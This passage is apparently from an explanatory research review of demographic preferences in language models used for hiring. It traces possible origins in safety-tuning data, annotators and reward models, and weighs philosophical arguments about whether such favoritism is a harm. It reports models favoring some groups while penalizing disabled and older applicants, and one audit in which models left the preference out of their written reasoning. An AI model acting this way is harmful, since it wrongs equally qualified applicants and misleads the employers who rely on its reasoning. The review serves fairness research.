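Wang and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which models infer greater ability from the same credentials when the candidate belongs to a disadvantaged group. A simple bonus for group membership would be the same for strong and weak resumes, but in the tuned models, part of the advantage grew with the strength of the resume.

This is clearest for general skills. For a White man without a disability, a one-standard-deviation increase in skills added 0.19 to the log-odds that a tuned model would choose him. The same increase added a further 0.13 if the candidate was a woman, 0.12 if the candidate was Black and 0.14 if the candidate had a disability. Women and Black candidates also got slightly more credit for each year of work experience, while disabled candidates got slightly less.

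The opposite happened when a resume showed no work experience, which also hid the candidate's general skills. The tuned models marked women down by 0.067 more than the pre-trained versions did, Black candidates by 0.054 more and disabled candidates by 0.072 more. The models seem to judge disadvantaged candidates more harshly when a resume gives little information about them, and more favorably when it shows a strong record.

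The researchers estimated that, among candidates with average qualifications, women gained 0.140 from the change in how tuned models reward credentials, Black candidates gained 0.061, and disabled candidates gained 0.037. The average penalty for missing information was much smaller, between 0.011 and 0.015 for each group.

This pattern fits an inference about obstacles better than a flat bonus. But the pre-trained models also gave each group extra credit for general skills, and post-training increased that credit by roughly 180% to 420%, depending on the group. That is again close to how much responses to qualifications grew in general. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the inferences are accurate.

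### Why do disability and age fare worse?

A general push toward disadvantaged groups should also have helped disabled and older people. To explain why disability was different, Wang and colleagues examined the example answers used to train Olmo 3. Only about 5% of the roughly 2.15 million examples (110,295) are safety data. Of these safety examples, 5.8% mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability.

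The differences are wider for examples with more content about a group. Examples about how people perceive or treat disabled people were 22% rarer than equivalent examples about gender and 33% rarer than those about race. Examples with arguments for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. Language models sorted the examples, and their labels matched those of human readers at least 98% of the time.

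Three groups in one dataset are too few to establish the suggested explanation, that models learned to favor the groups defended most in their safety data. By these counts, race got more supportive attention than gender in the safety data, yet women had a larger advantage than Black candidates across the tuned models. Models also penalized disabled candidates before any safety training.

Wang and colleagues then changed one candidate's label in the larger Olmo 3, for instance from no disability to a disability, and measured how far this moved the model's activations toward choosing that candidate. Post-training changed this effect at the final layer by +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates and −0.083 for disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the change was positive for all three groups but smallest for disability. The result for disability was the same in two other models.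 At the final layer, however, this measurement is nearly the same as the model's answer, expressed in different units. The measurement helps show where in the model the difference appears, but not which training data caused it.

Stating that a candidate was Black had a more favorable effect inside the larger Olmo 3 after post-training, but Bone and colleagues found that a closely related version lost its preference for Black names. An explanation based only on how often each group is defended in the safety data would have to account for both results.

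Age poses a similar problem. In Bone and colleagues' audit, post-training lowered callbacks for applicants over 40 by 3.6 points on average, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10-point gap against older applicants. The average age penalty grew by a factor of about 2.7, close to the 2.3 for the effect of matching skills, so this change too could be mostly a stronger response to differences the models already responded to. An older graduation date may also suggest outdated training, and a model that reads resumes more carefully would take that into account.

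Reducing one bias may also make others worse. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four techniques to ten models, each time targeting stereotypes about only one of race, gender, religion or profession. The techniques included adding an instruction to the prompt, making small edits to the model's parameters, and removing the direction in its activations that encodes the targeted trait. The techniques sometimes reduced the targeted bias, but they often increased other biases or made the model less coherent.

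The likely reason is that a model does not store each trait separately, so a change aimed at gender also changes how it processes other things. Safety training could have the same side effect on age or disability. But Chand and colleagues show only that such side effects are possible, because they changed finished models instead of training them on safety data, and did not test age or disability.

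### The experiment that would settle it

The direct test of whether safety tuning causes the preference is to remove only the safety data and train again. Olmo 3 is a natural candidate, since its pre-trained version and its training examples are public. Comparing a pre-trained model with its tuned version can't isolate the effect of the safety data, because post-training also teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and solve problems.

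Researchers could post-train two versions of the model with the same settings, replacing the 110,295 safety examples in one version with unrelated ones. For that version, they would also have to remove safety-related comparisons from the later stage that trains the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Each version would need several runs, because chance alone makes trained models differ. They would then test all the models, using both names and explicit statements to indicate group membership, and report the gaps between groups relative to the weight the models give to qualifications.

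If the models without safety data had the same preferences, overcorrection in safety tuning could not be the cause. If their preferences were clearly weaker, the safety data would be at least partly responsible.

To test for an overshoot, researchers could train versions of the model with none, a quarter, half and all of the safety data. If there is an overshoot, adding data would first shrink the gap against the disadvantaged group to zero, then open a growing gap in its favor. Researchers could also train a version on the same amount of safety data, but with examples that defend men and White people from unfair treatment as often as women and Black people. If that removed the preference, the cause would be the one-sidedness of the original examples, not the amount of safety data.

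A search found no study that removes only the safety data and retrains the model. The closest is *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), which compares two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same sequence of training stages with different data. One learned from comparisons between chat answers, and the other from comparisons between strong and weak reasoning on problems. Only the version that learned from chat answers developed a marked preference for harmless options, and the preference appeared during the stage that used those comparisons.

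This is good evidence that the content of the training data can matter more than the method. This finding may not apply to group preferences, because the study did not compare demographic groups. In Bone and colleagues' tests of the larger Olmo 3, the changes on race and age came one stage earlier, when the model learned from example answers.

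## Does it come from the people who label the training data?

Preference labels can give a model a group preference, and in theory a slight lean among annotators is enough. But there is little evidence that annotators' identity or politics caused the preferences that audits find. Annotators also can't be the whole explanation, because some pre-trained models already have group preferences. Five of the ten that Bone and colleagues tested favored Black names, and three disfavored them. (Annotators could still have had an indirect influence if the pre-training text included answers from earlier chatbots.)

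The favoritism could come from who the annotators are, for example that they are young or politically liberal, or from what the developer tells them to reward. These explanations are easy to confuse because a conservative annotator who follows an instruction to mark down stereotypes may produce the same labels as a liberal one who dislikes stereotypes.

### From annotator to model

A preference could enter post-training at any of five stages:

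1. **Recruitment.** The developer hires and screens annotators, who may share a preference.
2. **Guidelines.** The developer tells them what makes an answer good. The instructions may favor answers that defend disadvantaged groups, or annotators may read them that way.
3. **Comparison.** Annotators' preferences affect the labels only if some pairs of answers differ in how they treat a group.
4. **Reward model.** This model usually starts as a language model, so it may already have leanings of its own.
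5. **Tuning.** The developer penalizes the main model for moving too far from its starting point. A weak penalty lets a small preference grow.

The fourth stage usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes as a common way to turn choices into scores. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the chance that an annotator prefers the first is

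P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Solving for the difference in rewards gives r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P)).

The penalty in the fifth stage is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's answers have moved from the old model's, multiplied by a strength β. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give the formula for the model that best balances reward against this penalty. For two answers, it implies

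new odds = old odds × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one is more favorable to women. Suppose also that 30% of raters choose the favorable answer 90% of the time, and the rest have no preference and choose it half the time. The pooled rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, so the difference in rewards is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. With β at 0.1, the odds of the favorable answer rise by a factor of exp(0.49/0.1), or about 130.

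| Strength of the penalty (β) | Odds multiplied by | Share of favorable answers, from a 50% start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | about 130 | 99% |

When the penalty has a strength of 1, the model reproduces the raters' pooled choices. If the penalty is weaker, the model almost always follows a preference held by a minority of raters.

We can also work backward from Rozado's test of matched CVs, in which models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. If they had started at 50% and β was 0.1, a reward difference of 0.028 would produce that result. Raters would need to choose the answer favorable to women only 50.7% of the time, which could happen if fewer than 2% of them had the strong preference in the example. A preference this small would be very hard to notice in the labels, because an analyst would need roughly 20,000 relevant comparisons to distinguish 50.7%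 from an even split.

The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the lean exactly, that the lean carries over to hiring, and that tuning reaches the best possible balance. It also assumes that the two answers don't differ in any other way. If the less favorable answer got 0.49 more reward for some other reason, the two effects would cancel.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the amplification with 60 simulated annotators who compared answers signed with names. The researchers gave the annotators an average bias toward woman-coded and Black-coded names, though on race a third leaned the other way. They then tuned two models with direct preference optimization, which learns from the labels without a separate reward model. Before tuning, the models signed with each kind of name about half the time. Afterward, they put 96% to 99% of the probability on the favored names.

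The same researchers found a less predictable effect with real annotators. The 227 people in a public dataset chose longer answers roughly 73% of the time, and answers with Markdown formatting (such as headings and bullet points) about as often. Tuning a small model on their labels made its answers a third longer, but raised its use of Markdown only from 58% to 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. So a clear preference in the labels doesn't guarantee that the model will change noticeably.

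### Who are the annotators?

Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarize earlier research on OpenAI's and Anthropic's annotators. Half of OpenAI's were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and many were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic's were largely white. The developers also screened for particular skills. Anthropic, for example, chose people who wrote well, expecting them to judge answers better. Annotators agreed with one another 76% of the time at OpenAI and 63% at Anthropic.

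If annotators simply favored people like themselves, neither pool would be an obvious source of a preference for Black applicants. The two pools were also very different, yet GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 favored Black-coded names by almost the same amount in Gao and colleagues' audit. This comparison is only suggestive, because the descriptions of the pools come from the early years of the method and may not fit the people who labeled data for those two models.

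Annotators' favoritism toward their own group fits the results on age better, since young annotators might prefer young applicants. But half of Bone and colleagues' pre-trained models already disfavored applicants over 40.

Politics could still matter, because people of any background might want to help a group they see as disadvantaged. Lodoen and Orchard report no figures on annotators' political views.

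### Do different people give different labels?

Different groups of annotators do label text differently, though the differences are often modest. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Sap and colleagues that linked annotators' beliefs and identities to how toxic they found a text.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built the DIVE dataset to study such differences in judgments of images. They recruited 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 55%, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 57% for Black raters compared with White raters, and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gender and ethnicity figures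 fell to 52% and 53% when people judged how harmful *others* would find the image.

Age mattered more in a different task. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked with 28 models and judged them. Age was the main source of disagreement about which models were better. A pool of labelers that is unbalanced in one respect may therefore skew some kinds of label and barely affect others.

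None of these studies asked people to judge answers about whom to hire. A rater who finds more images harmful does not necessarily prefer a model that favors women or Black applicants.

### Identity or instructions?

DIVE also shows why the two versions of the explanation are hard to separate. Its images came from an earlier project, where raters trained in safety policy had marked 24% of them unsafe by majority vote and missed many cases of bias that DIVE's more diverse raters considered harmful. Training in a written policy evidently does not always make people more protective of disadvantaged groups. But Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the policy-trained raters, so they could not tell whether training or background explained the difference.

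It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether the preference comes from annotators' bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can show how annotators' biases differ, but not the average bias they share. If every annotator favors answers that defend women, the votes look the same whether those answers are better or the annotators are all biased in the same direction. A guideline that everyone follows could also produce the same votes, and Lodoen and Orchard note that instructions can introduce systematic bias into feedback.

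Researchers could separate the effect of the annotators from the effect of their guidelines by having two different pools of annotators compare the same answers under each of two guidelines. If the labels changed mainly with the guideline, hiring a more varied group of annotators would do little to remove the preference.

### What do reward models learn from the labels?

The clearest evidence that labels can create a counter-stereotypical preference comes from votes on Reddit. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to predict which comments got more upvotes in forums on topics such as legal advice. They then put a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" before the same answer and compared the scores.

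In one model trained on the legal-advice votes, the woman's version won about 90% of the time, and "I am black" beat "I am white" about 79% of the time. The researchers repeated the training starting from several different language models. These models had different preferences at first, but training on the votes largely replaced them, and afterward the models consistently favored "woman" and generally favored "black".

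No developer had hired these voters or told them to protect any group, so a preference of this kind can arise from ordinary people's choices without a safety guideline. But the added sentence described the person *giving* advice, not someone being evaluated. The reward models also scored answers higher when they included any such sentence, so they may partly have learned that voters like personal experience.

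Which group the reward models favored depended on their training data. Those trained on a public set of Anthropic's preference labels still slightly favored "woman" over "man", but tended to favor "white" over "black", although the results for race were noisy. Claude 2.0, however, favored non-White people in Anthropic's own audit. If the public labels resemble those used for Claude, this preference can't simply have carried over from the labels to its decisions.

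*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a similar result for a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Identical answers scored about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt described a person as white rather than Black, or male rather than female. Tuning compares different answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that every answer receives has no effect, even if it looks like a preference for white men. But answers also got an extra 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender when the reward model scored them with the version of the prompt they were written for. Tuning with these scores would reward a model for tailoring its answers to a person's group.

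Some of a reward model's values come from the language model it started as. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models trained from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same labels with the same settings. The Llama version gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, and the Gemma version to words about relationships. The difference narrowed early in training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons, and removing most of it took more than 100,000.

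In the Reddit experiment, by contrast, the labels mostly overrode the starting models' preferences about race and gender. The starting model's influence may depend on how consistently the labels point in one direction. In either case, finding a value in a reward model does not prove that its annotators held it.

### Do reward models share their annotators' opinions?

Elle compared the opinions of seven open reward models with those of American survey respondents. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, and poorly matched several religious groups and people with strong political views. If reward models passed on the views of young, liberal annotators, one might expect their opinions to resemble those of young liberals instead. The choice of reward model strongly affected how well opinions matched overall, but the ranking of the groups was fairly consistent.

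This is evidence against a simple link, but the comparison has a weakness. Elle converted each model's scores into a distribution of opinions. A reward model that gives every answer a similar score produces an even distribution, so it would match any group whose members are divided, whether or not its scores reflect their views.

The models also did not consistently oppose stereotypes. In one test, two of them preferred stereotyped sentences to ones that contradicted the stereotype, and several others showed little preference. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so current reward models may differ.

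Lai and colleagues compared four small Llama and Qwen models with annotators who had rated offensive text. They focused on cases where a model chose a label that no annotator had, and used the model's uncertainty in those cases to measure which annotators it resembled. When they built the models' profiles from three other datasets, the models were least similar to men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, even though these men were the largest group of annotators, with 169 people. They conclude that adding more annotators from a group may not bring models closer to its views.

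That conclusion goes further than the evidence. These annotators rated the test data and had no known role in training the models, so the result cannot show what happens when a group supplies more training labels. The difference was also small. About 21% to 22% of the young African men were among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In a group of 169, that is about six fewer people than expected, which is well within ordinary random variation.

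### Changing only the raters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of the link. The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts related to gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then tuned seven models separately on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

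Models tuned on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those tuned on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives'. The raters' identity can therefore change a model, but here it mattered less than how the researchers processed the ratings. Tuning on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when the researchers kept only the majority opinion, a difference more than twice as large as the effect of the raters' gender.

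The effects also appeared only in the quality that people had rated. Tuning models on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not significantly change their emotional awareness, and when models were tuned on ratings of emotional awareness, the raters' politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity. If effects don't carry over between two qualities of the same conversations, we can't assume that a difference in how people rate toxicity will affect decisions about job applicants.

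A search found no study that changes only the pool of annotators and then runs a hiring audit, so the link between annotators' identity and a model's hiring preferences remains untested. Suitable data are scarce. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses PRISM, a 2024 dataset that links preference labels to detailed information about the annotators, and notes that public datasets rarely include such information. Ferrara and colleagues know of no public preference dataset that both identifies its annotators and has answers marked by race or gender, so they had to simulate the annotators' biases.

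### Labels written by AI

Developers can also have a language model write the labels. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for instance, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. A reward model can then learn from these judgments as it would from human ones.

The more a developer relies on labels from a model that applies written principles, the less the identity of its human annotators can explain which groups the trained model favors. The wording of the principles and the leanings of the labeling model matter more. A principle that favors the less discriminatory answer could train a model to treat groups equally or to prefer disadvantaged groups, depending on how the labeling model applies it.

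Telling an AI judge to take a group's point of view does not reliably reproduce that group's labels. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that adding a demographic profile to the prompt pushed all of a judge's ratings up or down, and the direction did not reliably depend on the group. Rastogi and colleagues had more success with a small Gemma model, but its ratings still correlated only at about 0.23 with those of the people it was meant to represent.

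Labels written by AI models could also pass a preference on to new models. If early annotators taught a model to favor women, and that model then labeled data for its successor, the preference could persist after the annotators had left. It could also spread between companies that train on answers from each other's models, which might help explain why models from different developers often favor the same groups. Researchers could test whether labels transmit a preference by having two models with different hiring gaps label the same answers using the same principles, then auditing the models trained on each set of labels.

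## Is favoring a disadvantaged group a harm?

When jobs are limited, an employer who favors one group turns away someone who would otherwise have been hired. Whether the employer wrongs that person depends on what makes discrimination wrong. Philosophers have argued about this since the early 1970s, in the debate over affirmative action, and several of their arguments support favoring disadvantaged groups. But these are defenses of policies that people adopt deliberately, for a stated purpose. Most of them apply poorly to a language model's preference, which is usually an accident of training.

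### Equal treatment

For defenders of equal treatment, such as Gao and colleagues, a preference in either direction wrongs the person who loses by it.

The argument that favoring a disadvantaged group is a harm is most persuasive from the rejected applicant's side. Suppose two people submit the same qualifications and the employer calls only one. If the other was rejected because of his name, the reason has nothing to do with how well he would do the job, and he could not have done anything about it. In disputes over affirmative action, the applicants' records usually differed, so the two sides could argue about who was better qualified. They can't argue about that in a paired audit, because the two files are identical except for the name.

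The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* (2001, revised 2024) describes the main attempts to turn this complaint into a principle. Lisa Newton argued in 1973 that employers who favor women and Black people commit the same injustice as segregationists, because both violate citizens' equality. Carl Cohen held that nobody should gain or lose because of a physical characteristic irrelevant to the benefit at stake.

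Cohen's principle depends on what counts as relevant, and he accepts that a state may give special help to people who are old or disabled. Age and disability are relevant to that help because of the state's aims, such as keeping people out of poverty when they can no longer work. By the same logic, race is relevant to recruitment in a country that wants its institutions to be less uniformly white.

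That is a good answer to Cohen when someone has adopted the purpose, but it does little to justify a model's preference. An employer who buys screening software to find competent accountants hasn't given it any aim that makes race relevant. The equal-treatment objection is therefore stronger against an accidental preference than against an affirmative action program.

In Alan Goldman's version, reasonable people would agree to award jobs by competence, but a preference could still be just where opportunities are already unequal, if it makes later competition fairer. The preference would have to be measured and targeted, and nobody has done that for a preference the employer doesn't know about.

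### Keeping a group down

*The American Civil Rights Tradition* (Balkin and Siegel, 2003) contrasts two principles of equality. Anticlassification forbids sorting people by traits such as race, while antisubordination forbids keeping a group in an inferior position. Segregated schools violated both principles, so opponents of segregation didn't have to choose between them. A racial preference for a disadvantaged group requires a choice, because it sorts people by race without keeping that group in an inferior position.

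Owen Fiss proposed an influential version of the second idea in 1976. As *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction* summarizes his principle, courts would forbid laws that harm the status of disadvantaged groups. Under this principle, the direction of a two-point hiring gap matters. A gap against Black applicants adds to disadvantages they already face with other employers, while one against White applicants leaves White people's standing about where it was.

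Justice William Brennan made a similar point in 1978 about Allan Bakke, a White applicant rejected by a medical school that reserved 16 of its 100 places for minorities. Brennan argued that the rejection did not mark Bakke as inferior, and that Bakke would not be treated as a second-class citizen everywhere he went because of his color.

This is a convincing reason to think that a gap against a disadvantaged group is worse than an equal gap in its favor. But a gap in its favor still harms people, since a person who misses out on a job loses the same salary whatever their group's status. A reply to Fiss in *Boston Review* also sets a demanding standard, under which the wrong is a tendency to reduce a group to "pariah or near-pariah status". One employer's two-point gap would not do that to any group, in either direction. The antisubordination argument therefore depends on many such gaps adding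 up, as they do for Black applicants.

Someone must also decide which groups are subordinated. Justice Lewis Powell, who disagreed with Brennan in Bakke's case, saw no principled way for judges to decide this. Models that favor some religions over others raise the same problem, because a religion can be a minority in one country and dominant in another.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman offered a third account in her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* She argued that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, that is, when it treats them as having less moral worth than others. Whether an act demeans someone depends on what it means in its social setting, and the actor need not intend an insult. An employer could therefore demean applicants by using a model, even though the model has no intentions.

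By this test, a one-point gap against White men in resume screening probably demeans nobody. A chatbot whose answers imply that one Black life is worth twenty White ones is more plausibly demeaning, even though no one loses a job because of it. The account has trouble explaining the harm to an applicant who misses an interview because of his name but isn't demeaned by the employer.

Ronald Dworkin tried to take that loss seriously without forbidding every preference. He distinguished a right to equal treatment, such as one vote for each citizen, from a right to treatment as an equal. Under the second right, a person's loss must count as much as anyone else's, but a larger gain to the community can outweigh it. A school can meet this standard if it weighs the loss to applicants like Bakke and decides that the program's benefits are greater. When a preference goes unnoticed, no one has weighed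 the loss it causes.

### Compensation and integration

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1973 that preferential hiring makes amends for excluding women and Black people from the workplace. She limited the argument to equally qualified candidates but suggested it might extend further. Her defense fits the audits best because their candidates are equal by design. Thomas Nagel thought that tying economic rewards to credentials was itself hard to justify, so an institution could depart from credentials for a good social purpose without doing an injustice. Unlike Thomson's defense, his, from the same year, does not depend on past wrongs.

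Elizabeth Anderson's *Integration, Affirmative Action, and Strict Scrutiny* (2002) instead makes a forward-looking case for affirmative action. She argues that racial integration removes present barriers to opportunity and that democracy needs it, because an elite drawn from isolated parts of society will not know how other people live and so cannot represent them. In her view, the goal of integration explains affirmative action as institutions practice it better than compensation or diversity does. According to the Jesuit Social Research Institute's summary of a later book, Anderson adds that investing in segregated neighborhoods or enforcing discrimination law more strictly would not be enough, because segregation itself cuts Black Americans off from jobs and encourages stigma.

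If models' preferences served integration, they should be strongest where a group is scarce and disappear where it is plentiful. But in Rozado's forced-choice tests, models favored women even in professions where women are already the majority, and in Gaebler and colleagues' audit, they favored women for teaching jobs. An integrationist might want models to favor men for those jobs. The evidence on race is less clear, because a preference for Black applicants will tend to integrate any workplace with few Black employees, whatever the reason for the preference.

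### Do these defenses carry over to a model?

Critics of Thomson's argument, including Robert Simon and George Sher, said that preferential hiring compensates the wrong people. It helps women and minorities with good credentials, whom past discrimination probably harmed least, and disadvantages young White men who had little to do with that discrimination. Mary Anne Warren replied that sexism is common enough that these men have gained from it, or will gain from it, in other parts of their lives. James Rachels argued that some White applicants have better credentials only because they faced fewer obstacles. Sher answered that a preference meant to cancel unfair advantages should vary with each person's background, which a blanket preference for a group does not do.

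Thomson's side has a better reply than these for name-based preferences. Employers in the field experiments discriminated against the names themselves, so an applicant called Jamal has probably lost some callbacks already, whatever his background. The match between past harm and present advantage is still rough, because a model gives the same advantage to a Jamal whose past employers were all fair. The reply is also weaker for women, since Kline and colleagues found almost no average difference in callbacks between male and female names.

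A second objection is that no accountable body chose the preference. Powell accepted that a government may try to repair the effects of discrimination, but held that a medical school was in no position to decide on its own who owed what to whom. A software company seems even less suited to make that decision, particularly if it did so unintentionally.

One could answer that private employers choose odd hiring criteria all the time without asking anyone. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a single employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces does not wrong the people it ignores, because applicants have no general right to sensible criteria. But they treat race differently from shoelaces, and hold that refusing a qualified applicant because of her minority race does wrong her. An employer who wants to use race or gender as a criterion therefore needs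 a justification, and cannot borrow one from a decision that nobody made. (An employer who learns of the gap and keeps the model has made a decision, and could try to defend it.)

Applicants also can't see the preference. The models in Arcuschin and colleagues' audit didn't mention it in their written reasoning, so a rejected applicant who obtained that reasoning still wouldn't learn about it. Such secrecy isn't unique to models, since employers who favored White names in the field experiments didn't announce it either, but it weakens the comparison with affirmative action. The public could read the admissions policies of Harvard and the University of Michigan, sue over them and, in Michigan, vote to end them. People can't debate the size of a hidden preference or set a date for it to end. Publishing audit results would partly address this objection.

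Favoring a disadvantaged group may also be condescending. A 1970s essay in *The New York Review of Books* reports the view of some educators that preferential treatment reinforces a sense of inferiority among Black people. A hidden preference can't do this directly, because the people it helps don't know about it. But news of the audits could lead colleagues to suspect that any Black or female employee was hired with the software's help. In the paired tests, that suspicion would be mistaken, because the two candidates were equally qualified.

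How condescending the preference is may also depend on the reason for it. Giving someone credit for succeeding despite obstacles is closer to respect than to pity, but expecting less of people until they prove themselves is roughly what condescension means. The models in Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment showed signs of both, depending on how much a resume revealed.

Finally, the preference leaves out disabled people, whom models on average select slightly less often than equally qualified candidates. In a ranking with limited places, raising women and Black candidates lowers everyone else, including disabled White men, so helping two disadvantaged groups is not simply better than helping none. Wang and colleagues also point out that norms about race and gender center on equal treatment, whereas disabled people often need different treatment, such as an adapted workplace. Removing the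 models' penalty would therefore still leave part of the disadvantage in place. On an antisubordination view, a practice is judged by its effects on the groups at the bottom, so leaving out disabled people should count as a serious fault.

These objections do not refute affirmative action, and several have good replies when an institution adopts a preference openly. Given these objections, though, little justifies an unnoticed preference in a model beyond the hope that its effects happen to be good.

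### One model, many employers

Creel and Hellman's main concern is many employers using the same system. A good candidate whom one employer rejects for a silly reason can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same model, they will all reject the candidate for that reason. They argue that exclusion from so many opportunities needs a justification even if the model helps each employer and meets standard measures of fairness.

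Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If all ten use the same model on the same resume for similar jobs, that chance is one in two. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so auditing any one employer would not reveal the difference.

A small group preference can also matter more when every employer uses the same model. If employers decide independently, the loss from a one-point gap falls on different applicants at different employers, so each applicant in the disfavored group has slightly worse odds. When they share a model, the loss can fall on the same borderline applicants every time. Those few people would have a serious complaint even though the average loss for their group is tiny.

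Using several vendors may not solve the problem. Creel and Hellman cite image-recognition systems from different developers that made similar mistakes because they had all learned from the same set of pictures. Wang and colleagues worry about something similar in hiring, because the preferences they measured appeared in models from every vendor they tested. Human discrimination, by contrast, is concentrated among a minority of employers, which regulators can in principle deal with one at a time.

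That worry may be too strong for race. Several models in Gao and colleagues' panel had no clear racial gap, so the choice of vendor still matters. The worry fits age much better, because all ten models in Bone and colleagues' audit disfavored older applicants.

Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness, so that systems don't all exclude the same people. This would spread the losses among borderline candidates but would not remove a group penalty, because older applicants would still lose more often on average.

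### Does the preference cancel out human bias?

A screening model that favors Black applicants might make the whole hiring process fairer if interviewers discriminate against them. But the model's preference can offset that discrimination only for applicants who go through both the screening and the interview.

In a hypothetical case, a model passes Black applicants 1.09 times as often as equally qualified White applicants, and an interviewer then hires them 0.90 times as often. The combined ratio is 1.09 × 0.90, or about 0.98. If 1,000 people of each race apply and the model passes 400 of the White applicants, the interviewer might hire a quarter of them, or 100. The model passes 436 Black applicants, and the interviewer hires 22.5% of them, or about 98. If the model had passed both groups at the same rate, the interviewer would have hired 90 Black applicants.

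The result changes with who faces which stage:

| What a Black applicant goes through | Model | Interviewer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, then the biased interviewer | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| The model, then a fair interviewer | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| The model, then a more biased interviewer | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| A personal referral that skips the model | – | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If half of the employers have fair interviewers and half have interviewers at 0.80, the average of the combined ratios is again 0.98. But no employer is close to equal treatment, because White applicants lose out at the employers with fair interviewers and Black applicants still lose out at the others. The field experiments suggest this case is more realistic, since some companies discriminated far more than others.

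Even in the first row, the gains and losses fall on different people. Of the 436 Black applicants, a fair interviewer would have hired about 109. Eleven of those 109 still miss out on a job because of the interviewer's bias, while the model's preference gives about 8 jobs to other Black applicants. The group's totals nearly match those for White applicants, and that may satisfy someone who cares mainly about the group's position. But the 11 get nothing, so Sher's complaint about blanket preferences applies here too.

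The first stage may also influence the second. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened resumes with help from simulated AI systems that had racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. If interviewers defer to the model that much, their own biases will have less effect, and the final ratio will be closer to 1.09 than to 0.98.

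The field experiments measured callbacks, the stage that a screening model takes over, so their figures are not a suitable replacement for the invented 0.90. An employer who replaces human screeners with a model has removed their bias, leaving nothing at that stage to offset. An employer who wants to rely on the offsetting argument needs evidence about interviews and job offers, preferably from its own hiring.

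For other groups, the two biases may be in the same direction. If later human decisions resembled the callback figures that Wang and colleagues use, the combined ratio would be 1.13 × 1.04, or about 1.18, for women and 0.94 × 0.59, or about 0.55, for disabled candidates. An employer that wants to correct its interviewers' bias would do better to improve the interviews.

### When treating groups differently is correct

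So far we have assumed that identical cases deserve identical answers unless there is a special justification. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that AI researchers have taken this assumption too far. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They include hiring audits, such as Tamkin and colleagues' test of Claude 2.0, among these.

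They wrote 16,000 questions on eight topics. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four topics concern facts and four concern values:

| Topic | Example of a question where groups differ |
|---|---|
| Religion (fact) | Which of two countries had a larger share of Christians? |
| Occupations (fact) | Which racial group was overrepresented in a certain job? |
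| Law (fact) | To which religious group may a synagogue limit its search for a director? |
| Asylum (fact) | Which religious group could more reasonably claim persecution in a country? |
| Assumptions (value) | Is it more harmful to assume that a man in a wheelchair failed to understand a discussion, or a man with a new briefcase? |
| Insults (value) | Is the same joke about poverty more harmful about Africans or Europeans? |
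| Affirmative action (value) | Which group's representation among management analysts needs a greater effort? |
| Cultural appropriation (value) | Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party? |

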